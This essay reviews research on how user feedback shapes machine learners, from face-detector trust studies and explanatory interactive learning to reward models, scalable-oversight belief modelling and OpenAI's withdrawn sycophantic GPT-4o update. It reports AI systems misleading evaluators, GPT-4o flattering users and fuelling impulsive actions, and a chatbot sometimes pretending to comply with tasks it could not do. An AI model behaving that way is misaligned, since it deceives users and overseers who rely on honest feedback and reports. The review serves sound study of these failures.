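Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan reported three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (July 2026). In the first, 107 online workers saw the face detector get 80% of the photographs right in every round. Some corrected the boxes, and others only marked each result as right or wrong. Within each group, some people were told that the detector was updating from their feedback, and others were told that it was not.

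| What people reported | Effect of correcting boxes | Effect of hearing that the detector was updating |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Not significant (p = .050) | Not significant (p = .676) |
| Change over the three rounds | More negative (p < .05) | Not significant |
| Trust | Not significant | Not significant |

The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that people who corrected boxes found the detector significantly less accurate and trusted it less. The results support only the effect on perceived change, and just barely. The test statistic for estimated accuracy (F = 3.71) actually gives a p-value of about .057, and the one for perceived change (F = 3.95) gives one just under .05. The evidence for the two effects is almost equally strong, and weak in both cases. Honeycutt and colleagues also reused the data from two of their 2020 groups, so this experiment does not independently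 confirm the earlier one.

Telling people that the detector was learning had no detectable effect. However, the people who were told this did not fully believe it, and a stronger belief might have had more effect. On average, they rated their agreement with "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7, not far above neutral.

Everyone's estimates of the detector's accuracy tended to fall between the first round and the last, although it made the same number of errors in each. Even people who had heard that the detector was learning from them tended to think it was getting worse.

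### Improvement that did not happen

The other two experiments used text and produced the opposite illusion. A naive Bayes classifier, the same kind as in EluciDebug, sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The classifier was real, but it never changed. The researchers gave it faults that people could notice. For instance, they reversed its evidence for "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted towards history. It classified 80% of the passages correctly in each of three rounds of 15, and showed the five words that contributed most to each decision.

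A third of the participants gave no feedback to the classifier. Another third corrected its topics and rated its words, and the rest also chose their own five words for each passage. Both feedback groups were told that the classifier would update between rounds.

Among 144 online workers, estimates of the detector's accuracy rose significantly from each round to the next. The kind of feedback did not significantly affect these estimates or the workers' trust. Honeycutt and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 94 computer science students, presenting the rounds in every possible order. Estimates were again higher after the last round than after the first, but the rise was smaller. The round accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in estimates, compared with 16.6% among the online workers. The fixed order of the rounds may therefore have caused part of the original rise, though differences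 between the students and the online workers could also explain the change.

People who gave no feedback had no reason to expect an update, yet they saw about as much improvement as everyone else. So people cannot have seen improvement mainly because they believed the classifier was learning from them.

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that the kind of feedback matters. A face is either in a box or not, so correcting boxes draws attention to clear mistakes. Choosing the five words that best reveal a topic is partly a matter of opinion, so people who consider the classifier's words may gradually accept its reasoning. But the researchers never varied subjectivity within one experiment, and the text classifier also explained its decisions, while the face detector showed only boxes.

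A simpler explanation is that people revised a cautious first impression. After 15 passages, someone who had seen 12 right answers might put the classifier's accuracy at 70%, then raise this to 80% after seeing more evidence. The instructions in the text experiments asked how likely the classifier was to sort a passage correctly, and people can reasonably change their answer to that even if the classifier stays the same. In the face experiment, people instead estimated the detector's accuracy in the round they had just seen.

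### Expecting a classifier to correct itself

Smith-Renner and colleagues found a more clearly mistaken belief in their two hockey and baseball experiments, one using a classifier that was 76.5% accurate and the other using one that was 94.4% accurate. After the session, participants predicted how the classifier would now sort a message it had previously got wrong, and said whether they would feel frustrated if they had to use it. The table shows the answers for the weaker classifier, with about 30 people in each group.

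| Weaker classifier | No feedback | Corrected or confirmed topics | Suggested words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected it to fix the mistake, without explanations | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Expected it to fix the mistake, with explanations | 43% | 86% | 73% |
| Would feel frustrated, without explanations | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Would feel frustrated, with explanations | 73% | 62% | 48% |

People who had given feedback had good reason to expect an improvement. The researchers had told them that the classifier would use their feedback after the session, and this did improve the classifier on average. But about half of the people who had given no feedback also expected the mistake to disappear. Seventeen of these 60 people thought the classifier would learn from its own errors. Only 13% pointed out that the classifier had nothing to learn from.

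Smith-Renner and colleagues suspected that explanations would encourage this belief, because a person who can explain a mistake usually learns from it. They found no such effect. People also expected the more accurate classifier to improve, and gave similar reasons. One wrote that such systems "just get better at what they do the more they do them", and another thought the machine was gaining consciousness.

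Being unable to give feedback on the weaker classifier made people more frustrated, whether or not they saw explanations. Those who saw its poor reasons but could not respond were the most frustrated. With the more accurate classifier, neither feedback nor explanations significantly affected frustration, probably because there was little to correct. People still wanted to be able to give feedback, rating its importance above 6 out of 7 on average in both experiments.

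These results fit badly with the idea that subjective feedback keeps people from thinking less of a system. Suggesting useful words is as subjective as choosing five words from a textbook passage, yet people who suggested words rated the weaker classifier as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. But they trusted it more, whereas people who corrected the face detector in 2020 trusted it less. Effort cannot easily explain this difference, since naming three words for every message is also laborious. Giving feedback evidently changes people's view of a system, but nobody has yet isolated what determines whether that view improves or worsens.

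### Explanatory interactive learning

A system can also explain its decisions as it learns, so that people can see whether it is learning the right thing. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning. In each round, the learner chooses an example, predicts its label, and shows which parts of the example led to the prediction. The user then corrects the label or the explanation, and the learner retrains.

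Explanatory interactive learning is mainly meant to deal with answers that are right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's mark in one corner of the horse photographs. In ordinary active learning, the user would supply the label, it would match the classifier's prediction, and the classifier would go on relying on the mark. In explanatory interactive learning, the user sees the corner highlighted and flags it as irrelevant.

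The learner must then turn this correction into training data. Teso and Kersting's method copies the example, changes the irrelevant part, and keeps the label the same. In the spice jar example, a classifier relied mainly on the background, so it mistook paprika on a white counter for cumin. If the user marks the background as irrelevant, the program copies the picture of paprika on the dark stove, gives the copy a white background, and still labels it paprika. The background clue is twice as strong as the label clue, so the classifier must give the label clue more than twice the weight of the background clue to get both pictures right. The user does not have to know how the program makes the copies or how the classifier weighs the clues.

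Another method changes the quantity that a neural network minimises in training. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used a version with three terms:

loss = error in the answers + λ₁ × (reliance on irrelevant parts)² + λ₂ × (size of the weights)²

Reliance here means how much the network's output would change if the irrelevant parts changed slightly. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the two penalties.

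Both methods worked well on pictures of clothing to which researchers had added a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade revealed the kind of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without corrections got 97% of the training pictures right but only 48% of the test pictures. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised test accuracy to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. The method with the extra penalty also reached 85%. But a program supplied the corrections, and it found every irrelevant part without making mistakes. The result shows how well the methods can work with perfect feedback, but the experiment didn't test whether people give such feedback.

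Schramowski and colleagues tested a case closer to real use, with images of sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus. A network identified the infected leaves with 99% accuracy, but it relied largely on the gel under the leaves, which reflected light differently in the infected samples. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the researchers applied this rule to all the images. The retrained network relied on the leaves and was 95% accurate. When the researchers replaced the background in the test images with an average colour, the retrained network classified 82% correctly and the original only 50%.

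The biologist needed to know that disease shows on the leaf and not in the gel, and to see which parts of the image the network was using. Only the developers needed to understand how the penalty worked. But good corrections did not work on every learner. A network that used ordinary colour photographs, which contain less information about the disease, kept relying partly on the background whatever settings the researchers tried.

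Teso and Kersting saw a similar limit with small coloured patterns that two rules fitted equally well. Corrections steered one kind of support vector machine, which tends to use few features, towards the intended rule, but the same corrections had little effect on another kind that tends to spread its weights over many features.

### Judging whether a learner has understood

Both groups of researchers also studied what people believe when they watch a learner explain its predictions. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated learner that classified tiny black-and-white pictures. The students knew the correct rule required both top corners to be white. They watched three sessions with identical predictions, wrong at first and right by the end. In one session the learner gave no explanations, in another its explanations eventually focused on the two corners, and in the third they never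 did.

When the learner gave no explanations, six of the 17 believed it had found the correct rule. Eleven believed this when the explanations became correct, and two when they stayed wrong. Schramowski and colleagues ran a larger version with 106 people, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation. Wrong explanations again lowered people's trust that the learner had found the rule, even once all its predictions were correct.

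These people could tell good learning from lucky answers because they knew the rule and could compare it with the explanation. Participants in the face detector experiments saw only results, and many of those in the hockey and baseball experiments had to guess whether the classifier would change. But none of the people who watched the black-and-white pictures made corrections, so the experiments show that beliefs improved but not that feedback did.

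### The order of mistakes

In explanatory interactive learning, the learner usually decides which examples people see and when. This may cause a problem called an order effect, in which people's judgement depends on the sequence of the evidence as well as its content. Pesenti and colleagues were responding to a 2021 experiment by Mahsan Nourani and others, in which people who saw a system's strengths early relied on it too much and made more mistakes. A survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), adds that people who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated the system.

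Participants in Nourani's experiment chose which cases to inspect but could not correct the system. In the study by Pesenti and colleagues, 713 people checked the boxes on blurred faces, a task closer to explanatory interactive learning. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct box it covered.

In the single-session experiment, people averaged 0.76 when most of the classifier's errors came early, 0.75 when the errors were evenly spread, and 0.76 when most came late. In the two-session experiment, the second session was the same for everyone, and all three groups averaged 0.78. The samples were large enough to give an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, so a large effect is unlikely.

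The clearest order effect involved wrong boxes on difficult photographs. People who had seen many errors early placed their boxes slightly further from the classifier's; the average overlap was 0.19, compared with 0.24 in the other two groups. Their ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ from the other groups'.

An average of 0.76 sounds less impressive beside what people would have scored by confirming every box. The classifier's wrong boxes covered either a quarter of the correct area or none of it, in equal numbers in the single-session experiment, which gives these figures:

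| Average overlap with the correct box | As the classifier placed it | After people's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Wrong boxes | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| All boxes | 0.65 | 0.76 |

People greatly improved the wrong boxes but made the correct ones somewhat worse. Much of this loss may come from small adjustments. Pesenti and colleagues told participants to move a box if it could be even slightly better placed, and shifting a box by a tenth of its width and a tenth of its height cuts the overlap to 0.81. People also did much better on easy photographs (0.88) than on difficult ones (0.62).

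In the two-session experiment, the classifier was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time before its supposed update, depending on the group. Afterwards it was right 60% of the time for every group, and all three groups agreed with it to about the same extent. Participants mostly judged the boxes in front of them, whatever they had concluded about the classifier's progress.

We may learn more from this task about correcting answers than about correcting reasons. Pesenti and colleagues treat the box as an explanation of why the classifier detected a face, but Honeycutt and colleagues, whose detector used similar boxes, consider a box to be more part of the answer than an explanation of it.

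### When a good eye is enough

Teso and colleagues write that "once users understand, they can then provide feedback". People mainly have to understand the photograph to correct a box around a face. Pesenti and colleagues' participants mostly corrected the boxes well while believing in a classifier that did not exist.

Other participants judged just as well. In 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of the detector's correct results or more than a quarter of its errors, which removed only 4 of 157 people. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' study, participants identified the right sport for 91% of the messages about the weaker classifier, identified the wrong one for 1%, and were unsure about the rest.

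These people's labels also improved the weaker classifier, even though misconceptions about machine learning were common in the experiment. This is further evidence against the strong claim that feedback is useful only when people understand the learner.

Users needed to know little about the learner because the system had already made the decisions that require such knowledge. It chose the examples, presented a question with a correct answer, and treated users' answers as true. The people who photographed spice jars could also name every object correctly, but they had to decide which photographs to take, and they chose badly because of mistaken ideas about the learner. When people struggle to judge an image by eye, as with the most blurred faces, teaching them the learner's update rule is unlikely to help.

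False beliefs about a system's learning could still affect how much feedback people give. Someone who expects a classifier to correct itself has little reason to correct it, and someone who thinks a detector is getting worse despite their work may stop giving feedback. These experiments could not detect either effect because they required feedback from everyone assigned to give it, while feedback is optional in most everyday systems.

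## Language models trained on ratings and reactions

A ChatGPT user can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but will not see the model change in response. The rating joins a huge number of others, and any effect comes only when OpenAI trains a new version. This is interactive machine learning in a loose sense at best, because no user can connect a change in the model to their own feedback.

### How ratings train a model

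OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

People can't score every answer themselves, so developers usually fit a reward model, a second model that predicts people's judgements. Often the data are comparisons, in which a person sees two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a common method assumes that

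probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is A's score minus B's. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. The language model then trains against the reward model, which stands in for the people.

Suppose a wrong answer looks more convincing than a right one, and 80% of raters pick it. The best fit scores the wrong answer about 1.39 higher, because that gap corresponds to a probability of 80%. Asking ten times as many raters would not help if they all find the same answer convincing. The language model would learn to write answers that look right to the raters.

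These raters could know exactly how the reward model works and still pick the wrong answer, because they misjudge what the language model did. The people who rewarded Sophie, the cake-baking robot, for standing near an empty bowl instead misunderstood how the robot would use the reward. The argument that users must understand the learner is mostly about this second kind of mistake.

### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

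*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a 2017 experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded a grasp that had not happened. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wen and others, in which language models misled people who had too little time or skill to check answers and programs.

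Their proposal is to work out what the evaluator believed the AI did, and credit the feedback to that. They describe a behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball, and assume that a person's values add up across features:

true value = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + ...

rating = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + ...

R is how much the person cares about a feature, λ is how strongly the feature is really present, and ε is how strongly the person believes it is present. The two lines differ only when the person is mistaken.

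In the robot's case, let feature 1 be "ball grasped" and feature 2 "hand in front of the ball". In fact, λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, but the evaluator believes the opposite and gives a rating of 1. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw correctly solves 0 × R₁ + 1 × R₂ = 1 and assigns a value of 1 to holding the hand in front of the ball. If the learner accounts for the mistake, it instead solves 1 × R₁ + 0 × R₂ = 1 and assigns that value to grasping.

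The second learner still cannot infer R₂, because the evaluator has not yet rated anything they took to be a hand in front of the ball. If a better camera angle shows the evaluator the hand's real position and they give a rating of 0, then R₂ = 0 and the learner has both values.

### What the learner has to know about the evaluator

This works exactly only if the learner knows which features the evaluator cares about, how strongly each is present in every possible behaviour, and what the evaluator believes after each observation. Only the values, R, may be unknown. The theory also assumes that evaluators can turn their beliefs into accurate numbers, though an appendix covers choices between options.

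Even all this may not be enough. Lang and Forré prove that a learner can recover the value of every possible behaviour if each behaviour's real features are a weighted sum of the features that evaluators believed they saw. If no evaluator ever believes a feature is present, their ratings contain no information about how they value it, unless the learner knows something else about their values.

Lang and Forré's example is an evaluator who rates computer code and misses a security vulnerability. A simplified version with two programs shows both the problem and the remedy:

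| Program | Really there | What the evaluator believes is there | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid code, vulnerability | Valid code | 2 |
| B | Valid code, vulnerability | Valid code, vulnerability | −3 |

From program A alone, the learner infers that valid code is worth 2 but learns nothing about vulnerabilities. It could even infer that they are desirable, since that would fit the rating equally well. The evaluator notices the vulnerability in program B, so the learner can infer from that rating that a vulnerability is worth −3 − 2 = −5. It can then infer that program A, which the evaluator rated 2, is also worth −3 to them.

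Knowing what people are indifferent to can also help a learner infer values that ratings leave ambiguous. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand has to press a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator sees the grid from below and can't always tell which row the hand is in. In principle, the evaluator could like a press in the top row exactly as much as they dislike its mirror image in the bottom row. The two would cancel out in the ratings, which would look the same as if the evaluator cared about neither. A learner that assumes people don't care about the scene's orientation can rule this out and recover the right values.

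In practice, somebody has to know that program A contains a vulnerability the evaluator missed. If a tool can find it, developers could show the evaluator the tool's results before the program is rated, which may be simpler than correcting the rating afterwards. A wrong model of the evaluator could also do harm. If an evaluator sees that the hand is in front of the ball and approves of it as a first step, a learner that assumes they were fooled will discard accurate feedback.

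Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that a substitute model is good enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model could, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from large pre-trained models, whose internal representations may already contain the concepts people use, but they don't test this experimentally.

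The proposal requires the learner to have an accurate model of the user, which reverses the argument that users need to understand the learner. The learner also needed such a model when Daee and colleagues corrected for people repeating the estimates they had just seen. The evaluator can remain mistaken about both the behaviour and the learner.

### A small model that learned from polite thanks

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a learner misreads its users. A small language model (0.6 billion parameters) shopped in a simulated online store. It attempted 30 new requests a day, such as finding men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt in words. Every night, the model trained on the attempts a judge accepted as successes, and every morning it took an exam of 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100. Its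 starting score was about 13.

In the third of five experiments, the simulated users reacted more like real people. They might thank the model, complain, reply vaguely or politely give up. A separate model judged each reaction without seeing what the shopping model had done. For comparison, other runs replaced this judge with the true outcome, or had the shopping model judge itself after hearing the user.

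| Judge | Exam score on day 14, five runs each |
|---|---|
| True outcome | 62 on average |
| Separate reader of users' reactions | 57 and 55 in two runs, about 0 to 3 in the other three |
| The shopping model itself | 15 on average |

The three failed runs collapsed after the first night. Each had trained on one to three attempts where the user politely gave up and the reader wrongly scored the attempt as a success. The user who wanted loafers got nothing, thanked the model warmly for trying, and said they would "leave it for now". The reader gave this the top score, with 92% confidence.

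A few mistakes could do this much damage because the model had little else to learn from. On the first night, runs that relied on a reader used no more than six attempts for training. Most of what the model could learn was also simple, namely to complete a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. With perfect feedback it learned to buy something almost every time, though its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Training on an attempt that ended without a purchase probably taught it not to buy. Once it had stopped buying, nearly every new attempt was a failure, and some of those also received polite thanks. In the collapsed runs, at least 96% of the attempts the model trained on were failures.

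The first night mattered in other experiments as well. Seven of the 20 shopping runs that used some version of the reader trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and that run had never accepted anything to train on.

### Who misunderstood whom

Kongsilp designed the simulated users to react to whether the purchase was actually right. Most people reading their replies would have understood that the shopping had failed. The learner misinterpreted the replies, much as a reward-maximising agent does when it treats a hint about the next action as a reward for the last one.

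This supports the first step of the argument for understanding, that the effect of feedback depends on the learner's rule, not on what the user meant. It also suggests how knowledge might help. A person who knew that warm thanks would count as approval could add that the model had found nothing. But the experiment didn't compare users who knew this with users who didn't, so it didn't test whether understanding makes feedback more useful. The two successful runs count somewhat against the strong claim, since their simulated users didn't adjust their feedback to how the learner worked.

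Kongsilp fixed the reader, which interprets users' reactions, without changing the users. The new version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the old version. This comparison slightly favours the new reader, because its labelling instructions included an example almost identical to the loafer user's reply. In the fourth experiment, four of five runs were at 53 to 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after training on a single polite give-up.

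The improvement did not last. By day 60, the four surviving runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, while runs judged by the true outcome still averaged 62. Few of the accepted attempts were failures, but the cautious reader accepted only about two attempts a day. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause for the decline, since runs in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer accepted attempts.

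The fifth experiment is closer to the robot hand example. The model worked in customer service, changing flight bookings and shop orders for simulated customers who could see the conversation but not the company's database. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights, and thanked it although it had not done so. The reader correctly interpreted such customers as expressing satisfaction, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures.

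With a larger model of 1.7 billion parameters, the share of exam tasks completed fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. False thanks can't account for the whole drop, because the share also fell, from 23% to 13%, in runs that trained only on true successes. The difference was clearest in airline tasks, where runs with perfect feedback finished at 35% and runs that relied on customers' reactions finished at 2%. There were only three runs of each kind.

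These customers needed to see the database to know whether their flights were cancelled. Teaching them how the model learned would not have given them that information. Kongsilp therefore recommends that a model learn from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Feedback from real users can also make a model worse, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

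OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account from May 2 explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

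An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without any change in what users liked. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.88 to 0.66. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The weight given to users' ratings determines which answer wins, and users have no way of knowing what that weight is.

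OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none that it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on usage patterns, side-by-side preferences and the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was likely to favour the sycophancy that the ratings had encouraged. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

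Nobody measured what users thought their ratings did. Some may have thought they were only telling the company, perhaps truthfully, that they had enjoyed an answer. Others may have known that their ratings trained the model and wanted more answers like that one. So the episode is evidence that a feedback signal can make a model worse, but not that users' ignorance was the cause. OpenAI's view that the ratings contributed is itself an early assessment of several changes made at once, not the result of an experiment that removed them one at a time.

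OpenAI wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly" and did not blame its users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so one better-informed user would have made no difference to the model, whereas the developers could change the weight of everybody's ratings.

### What chatbot users believe about their feedback

A user can influence a chatbot in several ways that are easy to confuse. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes the model's weights, which stay fixed while people use it, from the text of the current conversation and from memories that the product stores elsewhere. The company may also keep conversations and use them to train later models.

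| What the user does | What it can affect |
|---|---|
| Corrects an answer | The rest of that conversation |
| Lets the chatbot save a fact about them | Their own later conversations |
| Rates an answer | A later version of the model, for everyone |

A chatbot that apologises and then gets the answer right may seem to have learned something permanent. According to Lin, confusing the kinds of memory can lead people to trust such apparent learning too much or, conversely, to assume that a product stores nothing.

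Interviews suggest that users do have these confusions. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, asked 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation, and some thought the company trained the model further on their chats. Others thought the system summarised conversations and stored selected points separately, which is closest to the truth. Many admitted that they did not know. The participants who had never used the feature included an AI researcher.

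Each wrong belief could change what people do. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation may start a new chat to get rid of a bad instruction, even though a saved memory would carry over. Someone who thinks every chat trains the model may withhold information that would have improved the answers they get. Zhang and colleagues found participants who started new chats for this reason and others who withheld personal details, but they did not measure whether this made the chatbot less useful to them.

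People may misunderstand how a setting works even when they know what it is for. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional or social support. One setting in the survey let users keep their conversations out of training. Participants had to choose the correct definition of each setting they saw, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks. The rest still had difficulty understanding how the training setting worked, and often doubted that such controls would work as described.

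Other users don't know that they can give feedback. In *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 16 people described what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. The five with little experience of complex tasks usually gave up, and one said, "I didn't know it was possible". The 11 experienced users mostly repeated or reworded their request, started again, or fixed the answer themselves. Several found it hard to explain what was wrong. The paper also cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Only about 4% contained feedback, and much of it was as vague as "wrong".

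In a second study, 20 people used both ordinary ChatGPT and a version with six added features to help them give feedback. They gave more and better feedback with the added features. As with the novices who learned to demonstrate movements to a robot arm, help with giving feedback may be enough to improve it, even if people learn nothing about the model.

Chatbots can also reinforce false beliefs about themselves. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations about programming from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier sessions. In 450 conversations, a user asked for something that assumed it had an ability of this kind. It plainly refused in only a minority of these cases, and sometimes pretended to comply. When a user asks such a chatbot to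 remember a correction next time and it promises to, the user gets false evidence about how it learns. But some of these users may only have been testing the chatbot, and many current chatbots have these abilities.

These studies reveal more about memory than about ratings, and none of them follows the whole path from a user's belief, to their feedback, to a change in a model. Researchers could do this by telling a random half of raters how a company uses their ratings, training a separate reward model on each half's ratings, and testing both models on cases where experts know which answer is better. Cen and colleagues' music listeners changed how often they rated songs after a single sentence about the algorithm, so an effect on chatbot ratings is plausible. The ratings could get better or worse, since people who know that their ratings train the model might judge more carefully, or might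 exaggerate to have more influence.
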